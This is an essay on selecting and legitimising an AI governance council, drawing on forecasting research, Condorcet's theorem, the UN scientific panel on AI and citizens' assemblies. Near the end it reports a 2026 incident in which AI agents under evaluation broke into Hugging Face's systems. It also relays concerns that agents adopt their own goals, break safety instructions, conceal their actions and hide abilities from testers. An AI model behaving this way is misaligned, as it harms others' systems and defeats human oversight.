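None of this research shows that wise reasoners turn out to be right. Someone can be humble, see every side of the headstone dispute and still be wrong about what the brothers will do. Much of a council's work would be predicting things such as whether a safeguard will hold or how soon a rival will have the same capability, and those predictions can be scored for accuracy.

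The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts' forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years he collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average they did little better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than outside them.

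The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their politics or qualifications. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain everything through one big idea and "foxes" for people who use many small ones, change their minds and qualify what they say. The foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields. The experts whom journalists consulted most also tended to be less accurate than obscure ones. This is a problem for a council because selectors mostly hear of people through their fame, and someone who confidently repeats one striking idea about AI for years is much easier to notice than someone who gives careful, qualified answers.

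Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions about world events. They put the most accurate 2% into teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% stayed in the top group from one year to the next, so luck can't explain most of their success. Short training and working in teams both improved accuracy. A long record of scored forecasts is probably the closest thing a selection committee has to a proper test of judgment. But nearly all the tournament's questions had answers within about a year, and it is much less clear that anyone can forecast well over a decade.

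Even superforecasters have found AI hard to predict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to predict short-term progress and long-term catastrophes. It checked the short-term answers in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. In another study that year, the institute asked specialists and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most said after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it.

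Superforecasters' years of good forecasts about elections and wars evidently didn't prepare them for the speed of AI progress. AI specialists were less wrong on several AI questions, which is a reason to have some specialists on a council, although neither group was clearly better across all the short-term questions. The two groups also disagreed about the most important risk, human extinction. The typical superforecaster put the chance of AI causing it by 2100 at 0.38%, and the typical AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly narrowed the gap, and the groups' accuracy on the short-term questions didn't clearly show which to believe. Some disagreements would therefore probably last on a council with both kinds of member.

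### A few wise people or many ordinary ones

Even if selectors could find people who judge better than average, a larger group of less impressive people might do better still. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for this in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Suppose that each voter is right with probability *p*, and that one voter's mistakes have no connection with another's. With an odd number of voters, *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

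P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick those *k* voters out of *n*. The total is the chance that the majority is right. As the group grows, it rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards zero if *p* is below one half.

If a council has nine excellent judges, each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least five of them are right is about 90%. If 1,001 ordinary citizens vote instead, each right only 55% of the time, about 551 of them on average will choose the correct answer. The majority is wrong only if that number falls to 500 or below, which is so unlikely that the citizens get the right answer about 99.9% of the time.

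The weak point is the assumption that people make mistakes independently, because people read the same newspapers, trust the same authorities and copy each other. Suppose that half the time everyone in a group follows one shared judgment, which is no more reliable than a single member's, and the rest of the time they think for themselves. The council is then right 70% of the time when its members follow the shared judgment and 90% when they think for themselves, or about 80% overall. For the citizens, the figures are 55% and 99.9%, or about 77% overall.

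| Group | Everyone judges independently | Everyone follows one shared judgment half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 council members, each right 70% of the time | about 90% | about 80% |
| 1,001 citizens, each right 55% of the time | about 99.9% | about 77% |

The council now does better than the citizens. With these figures, the order reverses once the groups follow a shared judgment about 40% of the time. The citizens lose more because almost all their strength came from the size of their group, and a thousand people who think alike judge no better than one.

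The council's lead in the second column depends on the assumption that both groups think alike equally often. Council members who went to the same few universities, sit on each other's boards and meet at the same conferences would probably think alike more often than citizens from all over a country. If the members followed a shared judgment 80% of the time and the citizens still did so 50% of the time, the council would be right about 74% of the time and would fall behind the citizens again. If all nine members always thought alike, the council would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single member.

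Selectors should therefore be willing to accept somewhat less accurate members to get people from outside the circle. If nine members judge independently and each is right 65% of the time, their majority is right about 83% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time but they all share one judgment half the time, the majority is right 80% of the time. Adding more people from the same circle hardly helps, because even an enormous council of such members can't get above 85%.

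Nobody knows whether the citizens in this example would be right 55% of the time. Whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers is a technical question that most people would know about only from the news. If misleading coverage lowered each citizen's accuracy to 45%, the majority would be wrong about 99.9% of the time. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it is of little help when people disagree about how much unemployment to accept in exchange for faster medical research.

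Council members would talk to each other, unlike the voters in Condorcet's theorem. Discussion lets members correct each other's mistakes, and it improved the tournament teams' results, but it can also let a confident chair persuade everyone of the same mistake. A simple precaution is to have members write down their judgments privately before they meet and then discuss the differences, which keeps most of the benefit of discussion without losing the independent opinions.

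### Whether diversity beats ability

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page make a more ambitious argument for mixed groups in their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The paper is popular with people who would rather rely on many minds than on a few excellent ones.

Hong and Page simulated solvers searching for the highest number on a large circle of random numbers. Each solver had a fixed search rule, such as looking 3, then 7, then 12 places ahead and moving whenever it found a higher number. When one solver got stuck, the next took over from the same spot. Hong and Page scored every solver alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. The random team scored about two points higher on a 100-point scale. The best solvers used similar rules and got stuck in the same places,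 while a random team usually had a solver that could find a higher number.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals. Two of these conditions are that no solver can always find the best answer alone, and that some solver can improve on any answer that isn't the best.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this work in 2014 in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. She showed that the theorem was false as first stated and needed an extra assumption, and she thought the corrected version was trivial. The solvers come from a pool that contains many copies of each type, so in a big enough pool the "best" group consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, which sometimes all get stuck at the same point. The random group eventually contains every type of solver,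 and the assumptions guarantee that together they can always move forward. The result follows almost immediately from this setup and gives little information about real teams. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness more than of diversity.

Most of this criticism seems right. The simulation also leaves little room for expertise, because its problems are circles of random numbers, and doing well on one gives almost no information about how someone will do on the next. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) tried less random problems, in which skill carried over, and found that groups of the best performers could outperform more diverse groups. AI safety is presumably more like that, since someone who has found ten flaws in a model's safeguards has a good chance of finding another. Hong and Page's solvers also agree on which of two answers is better,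 and council members often wouldn't.

A modest version of their point can be made without the theorem. If eight members are machine-learning researchers, a ninth researcher will probably add less than someone who has run a hospital or investigated plane crashes. This supports choosing members for different kinds of expertise rather than disregarding expertise.

### Who picks the members

The people who choose the council's members would have to apply all this advice, and they have interests too. Each way of appointing members gives someone some control over the council, usually well before it makes its first decision.

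The quickest way to fill the council is for a company to choose the members, as Google did for its short-lived advisory council in 2019. A lab knows the field and can give its advisers access to its systems. But it can invite distinguished, honest people who already agree that it should build the technology and differ only on the details, and then the most serious objections will never come up. If several labs chose together, each would probably want to block the others' allies as well as its own harshest critics.

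Governments can appoint people whom no company would invite. After a summit in 2023, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair an international review of the safety of advanced AI, according to its *International AI Safety Report* page. Bengio has been one of the best-known scientists warning about the technology, so political appointment doesn't always produce compliant advisers. But whoever is in office controls the appointments, and a government that sees its AI companies as a national asset may prefer members who won't slow them down. Voters can at least replace that government, unlike a company's board.

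A nominating committee puts some distance between the council's members and politicians, which is why Britain uses an independent commission to select most of its judges. The power to choose members then moves to the people who appoint the committee and write its criteria. Committees of eminent people also tend to pick people like those they already know and respect, so the council's members could all come from a single social circle without anyone intending it.

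A lottery is the hardest method for a lab to influence in advance, since nobody knows who will be drawn. A lottery among the whole public produces something like a citizens' assembly, which has its own merits but does not select for wisdom. Under any lottery, the organisers who define the pool gain a good deal of influence, as do the staff who later decide what the members read and whom they hear from.

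A committee could also combine the methods by listing sixty good candidates and letting a lottery choose twelve. A lab that hoped to win over the council beforehand, as Plato feared people would do with gifted youths, would then have to court all sixty. The drawback is that the lottery might pass over the best twelve. But this seems a small drawback, because measures of wisdom are so unreliable that probably no committee could tell the twelfth-wisest person from the fortieth.

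### How the UN chose forty experts

The United Nations recently went through much of this process for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel differs from a council of wise advisers because its members assess evidence instead of guiding decisions, and the UN chose them for expertise. But it is probably the most elaborate attempt so far to fill an international AI body by published rules, and a council would face many of the same difficulties.

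The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, created a panel of 40 people who would serve for three years without representing their governments or employers. The Assembly asked for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women. It allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

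Candidates for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had until 31 October to apply with a form and a résumé of up to three pages. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) lists the post as unpaid. That may put off people who want the money, but it favours those with a salary from elsewhere. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*, so about one in 65 got a seat. Three UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO, reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions.

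The rules do quite a lot to stop one country or institution from dominating, but they probably do less to make the members' judgments independent, since a Brazilian and an Indian may have studied under the same professor in California. The affiliation rule also still lets one company have two employees on the panel. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft, as members. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies.

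The Assembly handles such conflicts of interest through disclosure. Candidates had to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep the information up to date. They don't have to sell shares or leave their jobs. Excluding everyone with ties to the companies would deprive the panel of people who know how the newest systems work, which is a real argument for letting them in. But disclosure helps most when outsiders can read the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained in July that the panel had published no individual declarations. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

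The General Assembly made the final appointments on 12 February 2026. It would probably have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, as the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported.

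Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying he had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all forty names together, Ukraine could not reject one person and accept the rest. When appointments are made by list, members commonly have formal approval of the whole list, but the people who draw it up have most of the control.

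The United States voted against the panel even though the panel only writes reports. Its members can't set rules, enforce standards or recommend policies, because the Assembly told them to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They must also leave military uses of AI alone. The United States is home to most of the leading labs, and it would presumably fight much harder over the membership of a council that could block a release.

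Governments had argued over control of the panel before it existed. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, says the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some link to the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which a separate council of member states could review the experts' annual report and comment on it. The negotiators chose the more independent design but couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so they left the panel's forty members, who mostly meet online, to write their own.

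The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked quickly all the same. At its first meeting, on 3 March, it elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Four months later it published its *Preliminary Report*, which covers subjects from economics to child safety. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each full assessment, partly because governments and outside scientists review so many drafts. The *Preliminary Report*'s central warning was that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. It also described a problem any council would face: policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

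Speed may have hurt the report. Tucker and colleagues thought that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements, since it wrote only that "no member endorses every point" without explaining who disagreed about what. Readers therefore can't tell whether forty people reached the same view independently or a few persuaded the rest, which matters because Condorcet's theorem assumes independent judgments. Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the report concentrated on catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, much as the research of some prominent members does. That focus could be a sound judgment about what matters most, or it could reflect who was on the panel. At least one of the critics was not hostile to the whole idea, since Dignum had served on the earlier UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

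Bengio's position shows how a small circle can form. The British government chose him for one international review, and the panel's members elected him to lead another. Both choices are defensible because he is among the most respected scientists in the field. But if every selector chooses the same person, several bodies will share that person's blind spots.

In September the panel published its first brief on a single event, an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what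 they have done. It added that it was not predicting a severe loss of control. The brief took only a couple of months and would be useful for a council to build on, but the panel did not say what OpenAI or any government should do next, because its mandate requires it to leave that open.

Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Such ties make the panel's findings easier to dismiss, though they don't show that anyone changed a finding, and it would be hard to find forty leading AI experts with no financial ties to the industry. In July, Tucker and colleagues had already proposed publishing every member's interests and setting up a standing committee that could make a member sit out a discussion. The General Assembly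 will have a chance to revise the panel's terms in its session that begins in 2027.

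## By what right a council would decide for everyone

Suppose a council blocks a new model that a hospital in Nairobi hoped to use. The patients might accept that all twelve members are wise and still ask who gave the council the right to decide. Political scientists call this right legitimacy, and a body can make very good decisions without having it. If Estlund is right that wisdom doesn't confer legitimacy, a council with more than advisory power needs another source of it.

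### Having a say and getting good results

A council's right to decide for everyone could come from two main sources. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, explains them through Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Government "by the people" has input legitimacy because its decisions start from what the people affected want, usually expressed through elections, so people obey rules that are in some sense their own. Government "for the people" has output legitimacy because its decisions serve the common interest by dealing with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation can't solve. Both are supposed to explain why people should comply with decisions they dislike.

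Most governments can claim some input legitimacy and some output legitimacy. A council of wise advisers could claim hardly any input legitimacy, because nobody would have voted for its members and they would not represent anyone. Its claim to be obeyed would rest almost entirely on its decisions turning out well.

In a later essay, Scharpf says that on reflection he would give output legitimacy priority, because people need government in the first place to reach goals that individuals and markets can't. Slowing an AI race is such a goal, because each lab has a reason to keep going as long as its rivals do. If a council could slow the race and nothing else could, people would have a good reason to obey it.

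Scharpf's concept of output legitimacy requires more than good results. It also includes arrangements that keep rulers working for the public rather than for themselves, such as constitutional rights, independent courts, open debate and elections the rulers might lose. A council without these arrangements would have weak output legitimacy even if its members were admirable.

A council would also have no results on its first day, when it would already need the right to decide. People would have to obey it based on a forecast of how well it would decide. This is less of a problem for bodies that make the same kind of decision repeatedly. A central bank that aims for 2% inflation gets a new figure every month, and after ten years anyone can see roughly how well it has done. A council might make three or four major decisions in that time, each about a very different model.

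The results of those decisions would often be impossible to interpret. If the council delays a model for six months and no disaster follows, its supporters will say that the delay worked, while the lab will say that the model was always safe and that patients lost six months of drug research. Nobody can know what would have happened without the delay. Even people who agree on what happened may disagree about whether the result was good.

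Under output legitimacy, people put up with a body while it performs well and withdraw their support when it doesn't. Withdrawing support is little use if the council's one bad decision is to approve a model that helps somebody start a pandemic. Good results are therefore a reasonable basis for a council's authority over small, frequent decisions, such as whether a particular safety test is good enough, but a poor basis for its authority over the rare, enormous decisions that are the usual reason for wanting a council of the wise.

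### Central banks, courts and Tucker's conditions

The best reply is that democracies already let unelected people make very important decisions. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni report in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU* that Scharpf himself makes this point, listing constitutional courts, central banks, criminal prosecution and technical administration. Central bankers can raise the mortgage payments of millions of people who never voted for them, and constitutional judges can strike down laws that a majority wanted. Hardly anyone calls a country an oligarchy because its central bank is independent, though One Project, a campaign group, writes in *How to Make AI* that anything short of democratic governance is "a priesthood or oligarchy".

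In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out when this sort of delegation is acceptable. He defends independent central banks but thinks unelected officials hold too much power overall. He doesn't accept expertise as a sufficient reason to give them power, because if politicians lack knowledge, an independent body can advise them in public and leave the decision to them.

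Tucker argues that independence is justified because governments have trouble keeping promises. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. People know this, so they don't fully believe the promise, and businesses raise prices in anticipation. Officials whose professional reputations depend on keeping inflation low, and who don't face voters, can make the promise believable.

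AI has a similar problem. A government might promise to block dangerous models and then give way when the next one belongs to a national champion slightly behind a foreign rival. A council whose members had nothing to gain from the release would make the same promise more credibly. This is probably the best argument for giving a council a veto, and it depends much more on the members' independence than on their wisdom.

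Tucker has two other tests for whether to delegate at all. The public must have broadly settled what it wants, and the agency must not make big choices about values or about who gets what. On the first, people agree that they don't want an AI catastrophe, but they have settled much less about how much progress to give up to avoid one. The second is much harder for a council to pass. Hassabis himself has raised the questions of what values to live by and how to share the gains from AGI, and Tucker would keep such questions away from unelected officials. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker admits that there is no neat line between politics and administration, and says that only politics can settle where to draw it. Even deciding whether a model is safe enough involves choosing whose safety counts and how much risk is acceptable.

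If a task passes these tests, Tucker wants the legislature to hold a public debate and then set a goal specific enough for outsiders to tell whether the agency is meeting it. He complains that existing American mandates, such as serving "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", leave officials to decide what their job is. Telling a council to make sure that AI benefits humanity would be worse. It would be much better to have the council block any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, because testers can check whether a model does this.

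A clear goal also limits politicians, who could otherwise change policy by appointing different people. In a well-designed agency, Tucker says, "personnel is NOT policy". The case for a council of wise advisers, by contrast, is that its members would decide better than other people. If the mandate were clear enough for any competent group to apply, there would be little reason to look for the wisest people in the world.

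Tucker's reporting requirements are fairly demanding. Members should deliberate and then vote, one vote each, so that the public can see where they disagree. They should publish the principles they use, and tell the legislature enough for it to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement. *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of his book, explains that politicians must also plan how they will monitor the agency, and object openly if they think it is failing.

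Secrecy would make this difficult. Tucker describes the same problem with bank supervisors, who say they can't publish a bank's true condition, so nobody can judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. A council couldn't publish the details of how a model helps with weapons, and labs would object to it publishing much else. It could show its full reasons to a few legislators in private and publish them later, but most people would still have to take its word until then.

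Tucker wants officials to have secure jobs, since an official who can lose a post over one unpopular decision isn't independent. In his view, they are accountable because the legislature can abolish the institution itself. Writing for the Cato Institute, he says an independent central bank exists "at the assembly's pleasure". Parliament could abolish a national council in the same way, but no single parliament could abolish one created by treaty, so its members might be secure in a way that Tucker never intended.

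He also wants legislators to decide in advance what happens when an emergency takes an agency to the limits of its powers. He usually says the agency should go back to elected politicians, who can extend its powers temporarily. An AI council might be in that position every few months because the technology changes so quickly.

A council could meet most of the conditions if it applied a narrow safety standard, answered to a legislature and had a veto. A council with a general mandate to be wise about AI could not, and Tucker would have it give public advice instead.

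Constitutional courts are a harder case for Tucker's rule about values, since judges decide some of a country's deepest moral disputes. But judges interpret a text that other people adopted, they wait for someone to bring a case, and the public can change the text. An AI council would have no such text. Governments could write a charter for AI and ask the council to apply it. The members would then have a better claim to be obeyed, though whoever drafted the charter would have made most of the important choices.

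### Authority over people in other countries

Tucker's conditions all rely on a legislature, and there is no world legislature. In Scharpf's example of the problem, people in France could lose their jobs when Germany's central bank raised interest rates, although no French voter had given the bank any authority. A decision in Washington or San Francisco about a new AI model could likewise affect people in every country.

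A world vote wouldn't give a council the right to decide for everyone. Scharpf argues that majority rule is fair only among people who feel they belong together, because the losing side has to trust the winners to care about its welfare. He quotes a thought experiment from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, in which Germany absorbs Denmark and assures the Danes that they will be fully represented in the German parliament, which would hardly comfort them. Scharpf thought that no political unit larger than a nation had developed a strong enough shared identity, not even the European Union, which had tried hardest.

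Governments can consent to a council's authority. Scharpf considers the European Central Bank's power legitimate because national governments and parliaments openly debated the bank and then decided to create it. Governments could also create an AI council by treaty, but this has a drawback, which Scharpf shows with a small model of three countries.

In an AI example, the countries are negotiating over how many months of outside testing a model needs before release. Without an agreement, there is no testing. Voters in country A want one month, voters in B want three and voters in C want five. Each country's loss is the difference between the outcome and what its voters want.

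| Agreement | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| One month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Three months | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Five months | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Three months is best overall, but A would rather have no deal than accept it. If B and C each give A something worth one unit, perhaps access to computing power, A's loss falls to zero. B's loss becomes one and C's becomes three. Both still do better than they would with one month of testing, so all three can sign.

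The result is good, but A's voters asked for one month and got three, while C's voters asked for five and paid for three. Their governments can't fully explain why, because the bargain depended on private information about what the others would accept. Parliaments can then only accept or reject the finished text. Scharpf concludes that international agreements tend to gain output legitimacy and lose input legitimacy. A council would lose a little more input legitimacy, because people whom no voter chose would make the later decisions under the treaty.

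Countries also disagree about who should sit on such a body. The American claim is mostly that the United States can get results, because it has most of the leading labs and can make them comply. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Calls for a U.S.- Led Global AI Watchdog* (2026) recounts that Hassabis's proposed standards body would answer to the US government. The institute welcomed the idea but warned that it would need protection from "domination by any single center of power". People in Kenya or Brazil could benefit from the body's work but could not vote out the government that controls it.

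China has no obvious reason to let a body that answers to the US government rule on its models. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which his government suggested basing in Shanghai. The United States would be just as unlikely to let that organisation judge American models.

Smaller states rely most purely on the input argument that their people will live with the consequences and should have a say. Developing countries sought more influence over nominations to the UN's scientific panel for this reason. Smaller states have the most influence in the General Assembly, where every country has one vote, but that gives a citizen of Iceland several thousand times the weight of a citizen of India. The Assembly also can't order a company to do anything.

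An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the most capable models, and two governments can negotiate much faster than all 193 UN members could. Most of humanity would have no say in it, though the two governments would represent more people than the labs' boards do.

The cleanest solution would probably be for a council's decisions to bind only countries whose legislatures had voted to accept them, and to serve as advice everywhere else. This has a serious weakness, because a lab might move to a country where the decisions aren't binding. But a council that bound every country would be claiming authority over people who never agreed to it.

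### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly

Some people who want more input legitimacy would replace the wise with ordinary citizens chosen by lottery (sortition), usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. Nobody votes for these members either, but supporters argue that a few dozen people who resemble the country and have time to study a question will reach roughly the decision the whole country would reach if it had the time.

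The most famous example is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which the government set up in 2016 and asked to consider abortion first. The constitution banned nearly all abortion, and only a referendum could change it. *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) describes how the assembly worked. A market research company recruited 99 citizens door to door, matching the population by sex, age, social class and region. A Supreme Court judge chaired the assembly, which spent nine and a half days on abortion over five weekends. Lawyers, doctors and ethicists gave talks, campaigners made their cases, and several women described their own experiences. The members then discussed what they had heard at tables of seven or eight, each with a trained facilitator. The public sent in about 12,200 submissions.

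In a secret ballot in April 2017, the members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the ban in full, 50 to 39 to replace or amend it, and 51 to 38 to let parliament make the law on abortion (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). In a further ballot, 64% said that abortion without restriction should be lawful. Of that 64%, 48% wanted to allow it up to twelve weeks of pregnancy, 44% up to twenty-two weeks, and 8% with no time limit.

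This went further than most politicians had been willing to go. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras (2018) notes in *The Irish Referendum on Abortion* that parliament kept the power to decide what to put to the voters and used it to make the proposals considerably more conservative. More than two million people voted in the referendum on 25 May 2018, and 66.4% of them chose to repeal the ban (Connecticut Public, 2018).

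The match between the assembly's 64% and the public's 66% is less impressive than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions and, according to Farrell and colleagues, polls already showed strong support for a more liberal law. Admirers often cite the match, and I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* calls it "a striking correlation". Using exit polls, Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020) found in *The death of conservative Ireland?* that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal. The assembly may have persuaded some of them, or people who follow politics closely, and so knew about it, may have been more liberal already.

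Later referendums showed that an assembly's approval didn't guarantee the public's. The Irish government held two in March 2024, after an assembly on gender equality. 67.7% of voters rejected a wider definition of the family, and 73.9% rejected a change to the constitution's wording on care, according to Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* (2024). The leader of the opposition, Mary Lou McDonald, told VOA that there was little point in having an assembly if the government ignored its conclusions. If she was right, the public rejected the government's wording more than the assembly's idea.

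The 2016 assembly also had practical problems. The organisers didn't pay the members, and needed 152 people over fifteen months to keep 99 seats filled. Only 76 came to the first weekend. In 2018 the staff discovered that a recruiter had chosen seven new members without following the proper procedure, which cast doubt on some close votes about how to run referendums. By October 2018 the government had said nothing about the assembly's recommendations on three of its five topics, although it had promised to respond to all of them.

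*Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* also calls Ireland "a truly unique case", since no other country has held so many assemblies and seen their work lead to successful referendums. The assembly's authority came from the elected politicians who set it up and rewrote its proposals, and from the voters who made the final decision. Nobody can hold a world referendum on an AI model, and the Irish process took eighteen months from the assembly's first weekend to the vote.

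### Public panels on AI

AI companies ran some of the earliest experiments in asking the public about AI. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The same non-profit worked with OpenAI on a survey of about a thousand people. In a conversation that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, the politician and programmer Audrey Tang said the lesson was that nobody wanted OpenAI quietly adjusting a system for everyone.

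In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a language model that takes the opinions of a divided group and drafts a statement that most of them can accept. Participants tended to prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. A tool like this might make large deliberations much cheaper. But in all these projects, a company or its partners chose the questions, and the companies had no duty to follow the answers.

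Since then, universities and local governments have run their own panels. In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland, with participants drawn from 7,000 randomly selected addresses. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, 40 people agreed on 20 proposals, mostly about privacy, transparency and human control. Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 residents how its departments should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations over three weekends, and that no larger American jurisdiction has held such an assembly.

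These panels show that ordinary people can deal sensibly with questions about AI when they have the time. But the questions were about how a county or region should use the technology, and nobody has yet asked a panel whether a lab should release its next frontier model. Panels also need policymakers who will listen to them. *Lost in Translation (2025)* examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on AI, and concluded that policymakers in all three were failing to listen and respond. Written comments are a weaker form of participation than an assembly, but a government can ignore either.

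A permanent panel would be harder to ignore than an occasional one. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen already have permanent panels for local questions, according to *From Clicks to Consensus (2026)*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends one on AI for Britain. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reported that an Irish parliamentary committee has asked for an assembly on AI.

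The most ambitious plan is for a global assembly, which the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argue for in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They compare the AI race to the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat for days, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that another is about to.

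Landemore and Tang think that labs and governments would each be better off with a shared slowdown than with a temporary lead, but none can be sure that the others will keep to it. Outside evaluators can check, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom an American lab has hired and who use the lab's own definition of danger. A panel drawn from all of humanity, independent of companies and governments, might produce reports that everyone could believe.

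A panel of people chosen at random from around the world is a clever answer to the problem of rival claims, because it gives neither Washington nor Beijing control. Language probably wouldn't rule it out, since the European Union has already run four multilingual panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens each, as Fortune (2023) described. Getting powerful countries to accept the result would be harder. If the organisers drew a hundred members in proportion to population, about eighteen would come from India, seventeen from China and four from the United States. The American government might consider four seats too few. The organisers would also need China's permission to recruit there, and people elsewhere would wonder how freely the Chinese members could speak. The panel would still depend on technical evaluators to find out whether anyone was cheating.

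The Noema essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says that a global assembly with local referendums would be the right approach if there were a few years to reduce the risks, but "we may not have that much time."

### Whom people want in charge

Survey evidence gives some idea of what the public would accept. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, put either government or technology companies in charge, and was either national or international. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

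People cared most about safety, choosing proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, although the difference in China was too small to be statistically clear. They also preferred governments to companies as regulators, and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The exceptions on international rules were China, where respondents preferred national regulation, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. An international council would therefore have the least public support in the two countries whose support it would need most.

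Respondents with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs also cared less than others about putting safety ahead of innovation. Almost anyone likely to get a seat on a council belongs to that group. Council members could be honest, careful and independent of the labs, and still accept more risk on the public's behalf than the public would.

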